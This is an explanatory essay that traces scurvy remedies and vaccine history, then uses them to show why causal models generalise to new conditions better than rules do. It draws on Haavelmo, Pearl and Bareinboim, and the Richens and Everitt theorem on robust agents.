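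The navy eventually adopted lemon juice because naval doctors such as Gilbert Blane kept pressing for it. Chick dates the regular issue to 1795, while Idle Words gives 1799 for the order covering all ships on foreign service. After two weeks at sea, each sailor got an ounce of juice a day with sugar. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810.

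### From lemons to limes

Doctors now had a rule that worked, and many of them thought they knew why. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, he wrote that the crystals worked as well as fresh fruit, cost less than juice and would keep in any climate. But citric acid contains no vitamin C, so something else must have cured his patients, perhaps fresh food they were eating at the same time.

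The theory that acid cured scurvy was wrong but reasonable. Acid slows the destruction of vitamin C, so sour juices tend to keep their power longer than other plant foods. Sourness was therefore a fairly good sign that a remedy would work. In 1847 the Edinburgh professor Robert Christison, who had seen milk cure scurvy, instead credited its casein, the protein in cheese. Anderson disputed this within months in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy*.

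When the navy began buying West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons, it was following the acid theory. BBC's *James Lind* traces the change to Lind's suggestion that acidity was what mattered, and adds that limes were cheaper. Idle Words puts more weight on the wish to buy from British colonies. Sailors already called both juices "lime juice". Limes are more acidic than lemons, so under the acid theory the change should have improved the remedy.

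Chick, Hume and colleagues (1918), in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, later found that fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the power of fresh lemon juice against scurvy. Preventing scurvy takes about 10 mg of vitamin C a day. Fresh lemon juice contains roughly half a milligram per millilitre, so an ounce (28 ml) supplies about 14 mg, while an ounce of juice with a quarter of the strength supplies only about 3.5 mg. The navy's lime juice was not even fresh, since it had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes.

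Almost nobody noticed, because ships had become faster. Chick, Hume and colleagues estimated that scurvy takes four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. The crew of a steamer that reached port in six weeks would have stayed healthy on lemon juice, lime juice or plain water. Every such voyage looked like a success for the juice but was no evidence that it worked. Sailors were also eating better on land. The men of the *Salisbury* had fallen ill within ten weeks, probably because a winter of preserved food had left them with very little vitamin C in their bodies when they went to sea.

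Polar expeditions were the exception, because they spent years away from fresh food. In 1875 George Nares took two ships, the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice. By the end of the first winter scurvy was severe. Half the men in the sledging party fell ill within five weeks, and so did some of those who had stayed on board and never missed a dose of lime juice.

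An earlier Arctic ship, the *Investigator*, had left in 1850 and gone two and three-quarter years without a case of scurvy. Its surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, wrote a book about this. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice of the book, credits a healthy crew, dry decks, flannel next to the skin, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness, and recommends a band to keep the crew cheerful. There were therefore many possible reasons for the difference between the two expeditions, and the Admiralty's inquiry into the Nares expedition reached no satisfactory conclusion. About forty years later, Alice Henderson Smith went through the Admiralty's records and found that the difference was the lemon juice the *Investigator* had carried.

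### The tainted-meat theory

By the 1890s doctors had good reason to distrust lime juice, and researchers had recently traced one disease after another to bacteria. Some doctors proposed that scurvy was a slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat. The idea that a trace of something could be missing from the diet was harder to accept. Carpenter explains in *The Nobel Prize and the discovery of vitamins* that 19th-century chemists had found that people need protein, fat, starch or sugar, and minerals, and assumed that an ordinary mixed diet supplied enough of the minerals.

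*The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, sets out the case that tainted meat causes scurvy. The explorers Nansen and Johansen lived on walrus and bear through an Arctic winter, without vegetables or lime juice, and did not get scurvy. Samoyed people who ate fresh reindeer were healthy, but those who went south and lived on salted fish often fell ill. The article also makes the fair point that scurvy might have declined in the navy for reasons other than lime juice, such as shorter voyages.

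In an experiment, the explorer Frederick Jackson and the doctor Vaughan Harley fed one group of monkeys meat from freshly opened tins and another group meat from tins that had stood open for days. The second group developed what looked like scurvy, and the first did not. A third group ate the old meat with an apple or a banana each day and also fell ill, though less badly. Idle Words mentions that the monkeys had bloody stools, which suggests that the bad meat had given them a bowel disease. The essay describes the trial as "a handful of monkeys", but the 1900 article refers to two or three dozen experiments, so the diagnosis was a bigger problem than the size of the trial.

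Fresh meat contains vitamin C and no ptomaines, so its success against scurvy supported both theories equally. Only less common foods could distinguish the theories, and Captain Robert Scott happened to try some on his Antarctic expedition of 1901–04.

| Food | If tainted meat causes scurvy | If a missing ingredient causes it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh seal or bear meat | No scurvy | No scurvy | No scurvy |
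| Tinned meat in perfect condition | No scurvy | Scurvy | Scurvy on Scott's ship |
| Fresh seal meat boiled until nearly dry | No scurvy | Scurvy | Scurvy on Scott's southern journey |

Scott's doctors had examined every tin as the cook opened it. When scurvy broke out anyway, Scott decided that a trace of ptomaine too small to smell must be enough to cause it. He put the crew on fresh seal, and the ship's doctor grew watercress under a skylight. The scurvy disappeared. But Scott needed light food for sledging, so he had seal meat boiled again and again to drive off the water. This was safe according to the theory that tainted meat caused scurvy, but Scott and both his companions, Edward Wilson and Ernest Shackleton, had scurvy before they got back.

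The sledging ration on Scott's last expedition consisted of biscuit, dried meat with fat, sugar, butter, tea and cocoa, and contained no vitamin C. Edward Evans, who turned back before the Pole, nearly died of scurvy. Chick had little doubt that Scott's own party had scurvy when they died in 1912. Idle Words calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, which seems fairer, because neither Scott nor Wilson recorded scurvy in the party.

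Scott asked doctors and Arctic explorers for advice before he left, and according to Idle Words they still blamed scurvy on tainted meat. But there was no general agreement about the cause at the start of the century. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) lists explanations that people still took seriously: a lack of fruit and vegetables, poison in tinned food, dirt and damp, and too much acid in the blood.

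### Finding the missing ingredient

The answer came from two Norwegian researchers, Holst and Frolich, who were studying a different illness among sailors. For *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy* (1907), they fed guinea pigs only grain or bread. All 65 died, after 30 days on average, and most had bleeding in their muscles, loose back teeth or fragile bones. The result was partly luck, because guinea pigs, like people, cannot make their own vitamin C, while most animals can.

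Holst and Frolich could now change one thing at a time. Guinea pigs that ate only boiled fresh potatoes died as well, but much later and without scurvy, so hunger was not the cause. Dried potatoes did produce scurvy. The researchers then gave nine animals wheat bread with cabbage. None of the three given raw cabbage or the three given cabbage boiled at 100°C developed scurvy. All three given cabbage heated to 110°C under pressure did. The cabbage was otherwise the same, so strong heat must have damaged whatever protected the animals.

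They also tested the acid-blood theory by adding chalk, which neutralises acid, to the food of 28 guinea pigs, but it protected none of them. Lemon juice prevented most signs of scurvy, but the animals that received it died about as soon as the others, presumably because bread and oats lacked other things they needed. If the researchers had counted only deaths, they might have concluded that lemon juice was useless.

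In 1912 the biochemist Casimir Funk grouped scurvy with other "deficiency diseases" and named the missing substances "vitamines". In *The Etiology of the Deficiency Diseases*, he admitted that many people still did not accept the idea. Trotter had kept the citric acid from lemon juice and thrown away the rest. In 1918 two London chemists, Arthur Harden and Sylvester Zilva, removed the acid and found that what was left still worked against scurvy in guinea pigs, according to the German review *Scurvy*.

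During the First World War, British troops in the Middle East developed scurvy despite their lime juice, and Chick and her colleagues in London tested which foods prevented it. They gave groups of guinea pigs different amounts of each food to find the smallest daily dose that protected them.

| Food | Smallest protective dose per day |
|---|---|
| Raw cabbage | 1.5 g |
| Fresh lemon juice | 1.5–2.5 g |
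| Raw swede juice | 2.5 ml |
| Raw carrot juice | About 20 ml |

The lime juice that the army and navy were using had no measurable effect against scurvy. Dry lentils and peas had none either, but after a day's soaking and two days of sprouting they were as effective as potatoes. An army could therefore carry dry beans, which are light and keep for years, and sprout them when it needed fresh vegetables. Doctors used sprouted beans to cure mild scurvy in Serbia and at Archangel in northern Russia.

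Chick's group knew only that cabbage and lemons contained something that heat and drying destroyed, but a test for it was enough to let them replace lemons with beans. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated the vitamin only later, in 1928, without knowing what it was, and showed in 1932 that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs.

The same knowledge solved a problem that germ theory had helped to create. In the late 19th century parents began heating cow's milk to kill bacteria, and babies who drank little else developed scurvy. A family that knew only that heated milk was making babies ill would have had to choose between scurvy and infection. Knowing about the missing ingredient made it possible to keep heating the milk and prevent scurvy with orange juice.

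### Smallpox, with less and less of the disease

People had a harmless remedy for scurvy but lost the part of it that worked. Smallpox inoculation began as deliberate infection with smallpox, which was why it worked, and people gradually learned which parts of the disease they could leave out.

| Method | What people knew | What it allowed | What they still guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variolation (Asia and Africa for centuries, Britain from 1721) | Survivors do not catch smallpox again, and smallpox from a scratch is usually milder | Protection at the price of a real case of smallpox | Why a scratch was safer, and whether bleeding and diet helped |
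| Cowpox (Jenner, 1796) | A mild disease of cattle also protects against smallpox | Protection without smallpox | Where cowpox came from and how long protection lasted |
| Weakened microbes (Pasteur, from 1879) | Particular microbes cause particular diseases and can lose their strength | Vaccines against several diseases | How the body becomes immune |
| mRNA (2020) | Which viral protein antibodies should block, its best shape and its genetic code | A design made without a sample of the virus | The dose, how long protection would last, and rare side effects |

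Variolation meant putting material from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin or, in China, blowing powdered scabs up the nose. In Boston's 1721 smallpox epidemic, about 14 percent of the people who caught the disease naturally died, compared with 6 of the roughly 240 people (about 2.5 percent) variolated by the doctor Zabdiel Boylston. The comparison is rough because Boylston's patients were not a random sample. Variolated people could also infect their neighbours with ordinary smallpox.

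British doctors added to variolation by making deep cuts and putting patients through weeks of bleeding, purging and a meager diet beforehand. Edward Jenner endured this as a boy. In the 1760s the Sutton family of Suffolk, who ran a large variolation business, used a shallow scratch and gave up the bleeding, and their patients did very well. The doctors did not know which part of their treatment protected patients, so they had no reason to drop any of it.

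Jenner became a country doctor in a dairy district where people said that milkmaids who had had cowpox did not catch smallpox. In May 1796 he took material from a cowpox sore on the hand of a milkmaid, Sarah Nelmes, and scratched it into the arm of James Phipps, who was eight. Six weeks later he variolated the boy, who did not develop smallpox. Jenner thought that cowpox began as a disease of horses. He had little evidence, but he may have been partly right. In 2017 scientists sequenced a smallpox vaccine from 1902 and found that it was very close to horsepox. Jenner also thought, wrongly, that one vaccination lasted for life.

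Jenner's discovery did not help with any disease other than smallpox. A doctor who wanted to prevent measles or cholera could only hope that some animal had a mild version of the disease. The second vaccine against a human disease came more than eighty years later.

### Pasteur's general method

Pasteur went further by making the mild version himself. In 1879 and 1880 his laboratory found that old cultures of the chicken cholera bacterium no longer killed hens, and that hens given these cultures then survived fresh ones. Age had weakened the bacterium, which suggested that some treatment might weaken other microbes too.

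In May 1881 he tested the idea on anthrax in public, at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort near Paris. His team gave two injections of weakened bacteria to 24 sheep, a goat and six cattle, and left 24 sheep, a goat and four cattle unvaccinated. At the end of the month they injected all the animals with deadly anthrax. Within days the unvaccinated sheep and goat were dead and the unvaccinated cattle were ill. One pregnant vaccinated ewe also died, but the other vaccinated animals stayed well.

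Pasteur let people believe that he had weakened the bacteria with oxygen, as he had in earlier work. His notebooks show that he used a batch his assistant Charles Chamberland had treated with potassium dichromate. This was dishonest, but it also shows how general the method was, since the sheep needed a weakened microbe and it didn't much matter how it had been weakened.

For rabies, Pasteur could neither see the microbe nor grow it in a flask. He passed it from rabbit to rabbit and dried their infected spinal cords, which became less dangerous the longer they hung. Rabies usually takes weeks or months to appear after a bite, so a doctor could vaccinate *after* the infection and still be in time. In 1885 Pasteur's team did this for Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old whom a dog had badly bitten, and the boy lived. (Many people bitten by rabid dogs never develop the disease, so one survivor proved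 little.)

Pasteur's explanation of immunity was wrong. He thought at first that a microbe used up some nutrient in the body, so the same microbe could not grow there again. If so, a vaccine would have to be alive, because dead microbes would not use up the nutrient. But in 1886 Daniel Salmon and Theobald Smith protected pigeons with bacteria they had killed by heat. In 1890 Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato showed that blood serum from an immune animal could protect another animal, which meant the body had added something to the blood, namely the substances now called antibodies.

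After that, a vaccine only had to expose the immune system to whatever the antibodies should attack, which did not require a whole microbe. In 1986 US regulators approved a hepatitis B vaccine that consists of a single viral surface protein, which the manufacturer produces in yeast.

### A vaccine from a genetic sequence

On 11 January 2020 scientists in China and Australia published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Two days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the design of a vaccine, using the sequence alone and no sample of the virus.

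The virus enters cells with its spike protein. A cell makes proteins by following instructions in molecules called messenger RNA, or mRNA, so the designers wrote an mRNA for the spike and packed it in tiny droplets of fat. After an injection, some of the patient's own cells make the spike for a while, and the immune system learns to attack it. To target a different virus, designers can change the mRNA and keep the fat and the manufacturing process.

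The two days of work depended on many years of earlier research. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and the best antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. By 2017 researchers studying the related MERS virus had found that replacing two neighbouring amino acids in its spike held it in that earlier shape. The designers made the same change in the new virus's spike. Other researchers had spent decades learning how to get mRNA into cells without causing too much inflammation.

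An older vaccine failure shows why the protein's shape matters. In the 1960s American researchers vaccinated infants against RSV, a common lung virus, using virus killed with formaldehyde. In one trial, 80 percent of the vaccinated infants who later caught RSV needed hospital care, compared with 5 percent of the unvaccinated infants who caught it, and two of the vaccinated infants died. One reason seems to be that the killed virus carried its key protein mostly in the wrong shape. Like the navy's lime juice, the vaccine came from the right source but had lost the part needed for protection. Vaccines that hold the protein in the right shape reached the market in 2023.

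The design for COVID-19 still had to go through trials. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. At the main analysis, the placebo group had 185 cases of COVID-19 and the vaccine group had 11, so the vaccine had prevented 94 percent of cases (1 − 11/185). The design did not guarantee this result. The German company CureVac used a spike with the same two changes, but a lower dose and mRNA without the usual chemical modification, and its vaccine prevented only 48 percent of cases in 2021. CureVac's vaccine also faced newer variants, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed. Doctors learned only after millions of injections that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men.

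### Did practice come first?

A sceptic could read both histories as evidence that explanations come after the remedies and get undue credit for them. Sailors knew that lemons treated scurvy centuries before anyone had heard of vitamins. Jenner didn't know how vaccination worked, and Pasteur's explanation of it was wrong. In 1980 WHO declared smallpox eradicated, which may be medicine's greatest success. The vaccine used was descended directly from Jenner's, and nobody needed to understand antibodies for it to succeed.

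Correct explanations could also be useless. In 1831 John Elliotson, a London professor of medicine, compared scurvy to suffocation because in both the body is sound but lacks something it needs from outside. Hemilä rightly considers this far ahead of its time, but Elliotson could not say what was missing or how to test for it, so his explanation would not have helped a naval officer choose between lemons and limes.

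The sceptic is right about the order of discovery, at least until 2020. But the remedies that people found by practice alone did not extend to other diseases. Variolation and cowpox protected only against smallpox. Once Pasteur knew that particular microbes caused particular diseases and could be weakened, his laboratory produced vaccines for chicken cholera, anthrax, rabies and a disease of pigs within about six years. He did not need a complete explanation for this, and the part he got wrong concerned vaccination with dead microbes, which he was not yet trying to do. The smallpox campaign also used more than Jenner's vaccine. Health workers knew that smallpox had no animal host and that patients were easy to recognise, so they could search for cases and vaccinate the people around them.

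Practice also did little to prevent bad substitutions. After decades of success with lemon juice, the navy still could not tell that limes were different. The acid theory made this worse, and an officer with no theory might have been more reluctant to change fruit. But he would also have had no way to choose a substitute when he couldn't get lemons.

### Why there is still no HIV vaccine

Scientists identified HIV in 1983, published its genetic sequence in 1985, and have since mapped its surface protein in near-atomic detail, but as of 2026 there is no licensed vaccine. The best result in a large trial came from Thailand in 2009, where a vaccine reduced infections by about 31 percent among some 16,000 volunteers. A modified version failed in South Africa in 2020, and another large trial, in the Americas and Europe, stopped in 2023 because the vaccine did not work.

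Researchers know a good deal about why an HIV vaccine is so difficult to make. HIV mutates very quickly, sugars cover most of its surface protein, and it copies itself into the DNA of long-lived cells, where antibodies cannot reach it. Variolation began with the observation that people who survive smallpox do not catch it again. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so vaccine designers have no such natural success to imitate and must produce a kind of immunity that infection very rarely produces in time.

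Some patients develop antibodies that block many strains, but usually only after years of infection. Researchers are trying to get the immune system to make such antibodies by giving a series of different injections. In small trials reported in 2025, the first injections activated the right kind of rare immune cell in nearly all volunteers, but those cells were still several steps away from making protective antibodies.

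Knowledge of HIV's parts has produced results sooner in drugs than in vaccines. Lenacapavir, which US regulators approved for prevention in 2025, interferes with the protein shell around the virus's genes, and one injected dose lasts six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV.

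## Why a causal model carries over to new conditions

The Royal Navy had no reason to expect from its decades of success with lemon juice that limes would fail, because that experience covered only lemons. Someone who knew about vitamin C would have known several separate facts, including how fast heat destroys it and how much of it lemons contain. Of these two, only the amount in the fruit changes with a switch to limes. They would have had to test some limes, but everything else they knew would still have been true.

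Causal knowledge carries over to new conditions mainly because it comes in separate parts. A rule such as "an ounce of juice a day" combines many facts into one instruction, so a change in any of them can make the rule fail. A causal model represents which variables directly affect which others, and how. When one part of the world changes, most of the model usually stays correct.

### Haavelmo's car

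The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the point with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Someone who drives on a flat, dry road can measure the top speed for each position of the accelerator pedal. The resulting table may be accurate enough to drive by, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can become wrong if any working part changes. It would also be wrong on a steep hill. A mechanic who knows about engines, gears and friction can work out roughly how a hill or a worn part will affect the speed.

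Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it keeps holding when other things change. The relation between how far a car's gas pedal is pressed and how fast the car goes has little autonomy, because it depends on nearly everything else in the car staying the same. The laws of friction have much more, because they describe one part of the car regardless of what happens in the others. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it may always be possible to find a deeper law that holds in more cases.

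A relation with little autonomy can last for years if nothing it depends on changes. It may look better than the full explanation because it is simpler. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is what it would do if it varied, from its factual influence, which is what it did in a particular set of data. When every steamer reached port within weeks, the length of the voyage had almost no factual influence on scurvy. A statistician could have predicted scurvy just as well without it until a crew spent the winter in the Arctic.

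### Observing and intervening

Records can also mislead people about what their own actions will do. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that open umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. The number of storks predicts birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but importing storks would not raise them.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes the two questions. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where x happens to be true. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody intervenes to make x true, instead of leaving x to its usual causes.

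Suppose two diseases, A and B, look the same to a doctor. Seven days of isolation prevent spread in 95 percent of cases of A but only 10 percent of cases of B, because people with B stay infectious for weeks. In one town, 900 patients have A and 100 have B. People with B feel more tired, so all 100 choose to stay in bed for a week, while only 100 of the 900 people with A do.

A clerk who follows up the 200 patients who stayed in bed finds that isolation worked for 95 + 10 = 105 of them, or 52.5 percent. If the town isolated all 1,000 patients, isolation would work for 855 + 10 = 865, or 86.5 percent. The first figure is P(no spread | isolated). An official deciding whether to order isolation needs the second, P(no spread | do(isolate)).

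A causal graph shows why the two differ. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects:

- disease → isolation
- disease → spread
- isolation → spread

The first arrow is there because B keeps people in bed. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat each variable as the output of its own mechanism. To predict the effect of ordering everyone to stay in, they replace the mechanism that determines who stays in with the fixed value "everyone". This removes the first arrow and leaves the rest of the model, including the other two arrows, unchanged.

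Leaving the rest of the model unchanged is an assumption, and sometimes a bad one. For example, an order to isolate might make people hide their illness, and hidden patients may infect others in ways the old figures do not cover. The model would then need another arrow to represent this effect.

Questions about what would have happened in a particular past case are harder still. The table adapts a comparison by Schölkopf and colleagues.

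| Type of question | Example | What someone needs in order to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How often do patients who stay in bed infect others? | Records |
| Intervention | How often would they do so if the town isolated everyone? | A causal graph with its probabilities |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient's brother have stayed well if she had gone into isolation? | A fuller model, which also covers the chance factors in her case |

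### "What if things had been different?"

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward bases a theory of explanation on interventions. In his view, an explanation shows how an outcome depends on other things, so that people can work out what would have happened if those things had been different. A falling barometer does not explain a storm, because the storm would still have come if somebody had held the needle still.

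By this standard, "a microbe causes leprosy" explained little in 1897, because the delegates in Berlin could not use it to predict what would happen if a patient kept living at home.

Woodward's account also blurs the line between rules and explanations. Pressing the pedal does make a car go faster, so Haavelmo's table describes a real cause and can be used to answer one "what if" question. "Isolate the sick for seven days" also reflects a real cause wherever it works. But these relations hold under a narrower range of changes than an account of the engine or the infection does. Woodward called this stability under change "invariance", which is close to what Haavelmo meant by autonomy.

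### Taking a result to another town

An official in a second town hears that isolating everyone for seven days worked 86.5 percent of the time in the first. Doctors there see the same symptoms, but only 20 percent of the patients have A and 80 percent have B. The simplest formula in Pearl and Bareinboim for carrying a result over is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is seven days of isolation, y is no spread, and z is the disease. The asterisk marks the new town, and Σz means adding up the results for all the diseases. So the official takes the success rate for each disease from the first town and weights it by how common that disease is in the new town.

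| Town | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% | 0.1 × 10% = 1% | 86.5% |
| Second | 0.2 × 95% = 19% | 0.8 × 10% = 8% | 27% |

Nobody could have predicted this fall from the first town's overall record. If isolation never worked for B, it would have to work for 96 percent of people with A to produce 86.5 percent overall, and the expected rate in the second town would be only 19 percent. If isolation always worked for B, it would have to work for 85 percent of people with A, and the expected rate in the second town would be 97 percent. The first town's record fits both possibilities and everything in between. More patients there would make the 86.5 percent more precise without narrowing the range of 19 to 97 percent.

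With the separate rates for A and B, the official doesn't need a new trial. Laboratory tests on a sample of local patients would show how common each disease is, and the official could then use the formula to calculate the overall local rate.

The formula works only under certain conditions. For each disease, isolation must be equally effective in both towns, so that no other difference between the towns affects spread. This is hard to check. If families in the second town sleep six to a room, a patient isolated at home will infect more people, and the official must include crowding in z as well. Somebody must also have measured z in both towns, and isolation must not change it. Finally, the first town must have had every disease found in the second, because otherwise the formula has no success rate to use for the missing disease.

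Some differences between the towns do not change the prediction for compulsory isolation. For example, patients in the second town may be less willing to stay in bed voluntarily, but the order replaces their own choice.

### Choosing the wrong variable

Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which someone could easily choose the wrong z. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately for people with different language skills. The mix of language skills is different in New York, and someone wants to know whether to adjust the result. Language skill doesn't affect how the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which may affect it and which nobody recorded.

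If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on treatment, outcome and language can be identical in both cases, so even an unlimited amount of it can't show whether to adjust the result unless we also know why the two cities differ.

Another mistake is to weight results by something that the treatment itself changes. A drug might protect the heart partly by lowering cholesterol. If it lowers cholesterol less in a second population, weighting by people's levels before they took it would give the wrong answer. The weights should be based on the levels they would have on the drug.

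The direction of cause and effect matters too. Suppose 80 percent of people with A cough, but only 20 percent of people with B do. Among coughing patients, the rule "a cough means A" is right 97 percent of the time in the first town (0.72 ÷ 0.74) but only half the time in the second (0.16 ÷ 0.32). The 80 and 20 percent figures are the same in both towns because they describe what the diseases do to people. A doctor who learned those figures has to update only how common each disease is, while one who learned only the rule has to work out a new one from scratch.

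Computer models show a similar advantage. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models that have the correct direction of causation between two variables with models that have it backwards. The correct model adapts much faster when the change is to the cause, as it is here, but it is not always faster when the change is to the effect.

No model helps if everything changes at once. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in image recognition. A program that has seen cows only in pastures can in principle recognise a cow on the moon, because only the background is new. A new camera angle may alter every pixel, and the program can then cope only if the change is moderate. If the cow itself looks completely different, extrapolation is impossible.

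The transport formula also works only for actions that somebody has already tried. It predicts how well seven days of isolation will work in the second town, but not how well 28 days would. To predict that, the official needs to know how long people with B stay infectious.

### Can anyone adapt without a causal model?

A causal model is useful for adapting to change, and *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, no other method can do equally well. The proof concerns agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program.

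An agent's regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible choice. A theorem shows that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. If the agent always makes the best choice, the model is exact. If its regret is small, the errors in the model are at most roughly proportional to the regret, and some weak causes may be missing.

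Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to judge who is most at risk without making random decisions to see who gets worse. To judge this well after any such change, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof shows how an observer could reconstruct the agent's model from its choices alone. For example, a doctor scores 3 points for isolating a patient with A, loses 1 point for isolating a patient with B, and scores nothing for letting either go. The observer knows these scores and wants to find p, the share of patients who have A when the town well is closed.

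1. The observer describes a mixed situation to the doctor. With probability q, the patient comes from the town with the closed well. Otherwise the patient certainly has B.
2. Isolating a patient from the town earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. Isolating in the mixed situation therefore earns q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.
3. A doctor who always makes the best choice isolates when this is above zero, which means when q is above 1 ÷ 4p.
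4. The observer varies q and watches for the point at which the doctor's decision changes. If it changes at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.5.
5. The observer repeats this for an open well. If the decision now changes at q = 0.3125, then p must be 0.8.

The observer has learned that opening the well raises the share of patients with A from 50 to 80 percent, and so must add an arrow to the graph from the well to the disease. The doctor never mentioned the well, but could not have made the right choice every time without taking its effect into account. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score, then works back through their causes until none are left.

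### What the theorem assumes

A doctor needs a causal model only if the best decision depends on the environment. If isolating patients were always best, the doctor could do it every time without learning anything. People often cite the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but Richens and Everitt point out that a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the theorem.

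The proof also excludes a few rare environments in which a cause has no effect on average success. More seriously, it assumes that the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that determines its score. This holds for a doctor making a diagnosis but not for one who isolates patients to stop an epidemic, because isolation changes who falls ill next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the theorem to agents whose actions affect their surroundings.

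The set of changes is also very large, because it includes changes to every relevant variable, even ones the agent cannot see, and random mixtures of those changes. No human doctor could handle them all. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle only some of the changes to have learned part of the model. That seems a more realistic description of a good doctor.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. If an agent can reliably reach goals that take many steps, it must have learned to predict what its actions will do, though an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned this.

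An agent needs more causal knowledge to handle a new environment than to pursue a new goal. To plan for a goal, it can rely on a table of what usually follows each action, even if it can't tell which of two simultaneous events causes the other. But if someone interferes with one of those events, the agent needs to know which one is the cause.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) required an agent to succeed on average instead of on every goal. Such an agent must still have learned roughly what its actions cause, but an observer generally cannot recover answers to counterfactual questions from its behaviour. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test, such as that between limes and lemons on a short voyage.

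### What critics say about it

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, praises the result but objects to the phrase "world model". The theorem proves that an observer could work out a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent has anything like a model inside it or consults one when it decides. Economists can similarly assign numerical preferences to anyone who chooses consistently, even if that person never calculates with the numbers. Richens and colleagues accept that their own later theorem has the same limit.

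Another objection in the post is that somebody tells the agent exactly what has changed, whereas real doctors have to notice that the well has closed. Richens and Everitt's reply is that adapting is easier for an agent that knows what has changed, so an agent that doesn't know needs at least the same knowledge. This is valid, but an agent that has to find out for itself will often fail to notice in time, so few real agents could meet the theorem's standard. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes up the harder case, in which the agent must learn about its surroundings from its own experience alone and store what it learns in memory.

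### Would a long enough list of rules do?

A defender of rules could answer the two-town example by adding the rule "where B is common, isolate for longer." A third town would need a third rule, and so on. If the list eventually gave the right action for every possible change, then by Richens and Everitt's theorem it would contain the same information as a causal model, even if nobody who used it understood why any of the rules worked.

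In practice the list would be far too long. Suppose 20 yes-or-no factors affect an outbreak, such as whether the well is open or the school is closed. Someone could leave each factor alone, switch it on or switch it off, which gives 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. The theorem also covers mixtures, such as a 30 percent chance that the well is closed, so a complete list would be infinite. If each factor depends directly on at most two others, a causal model needs no more than four probabilities per factor, or 80 in all.

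Somebody would also have to write the list, and without a model they would have to try each combination and see what happened. A causal model would let them work out any entry when they needed it, so they would hardly need the list.

A list of rules amounts to a causal model of a disease only if it is right about cases that distinguish between possible causes, such as two households that breathe the same air but drink different water. A list can be long without meeting this condition. The Mishnah has many rulings on ṣaraʿat, but they came from legal reasoning, not from watching who fell ill.

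### Deutsch on good explanations

The physicist David Deutsch offers a less formal test in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining what it should. In a Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone returns to the underworld and her mother Demeter grieves. A storyteller could swap in other gods, or another reason for the grief, and the story would still account for winter. The modern explanation depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the tilt would change the predicted seasons.

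Deutsch adds that good explanations have reach, meaning they apply to problems they were not designed to solve. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains why Australia has summer in December, and the same explanation applies to the seasons on Mars. If the Greeks had heard about Australia's summer, they could have saved their myth of the seasons by deciding that Demeter sends the warmth elsewhere when she is sad.

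The tainted-meat theory of scurvy was easy to vary in the same way. Scott allowed for poison too faint to smell, so even meat that smelled fresh was not evidence against the theory.

Many LessWrong readers prefer to judge theories by probability, and a common objection there is that Deutsch has renamed a familiar idea. A theory that allows ten outcomes equally gives each a probability of 10 percent. A rival that allows only one of them gets ten times as much support if that outcome occurs. On this view, theories that are easy to vary do badly because they spread probability over many outcomes.

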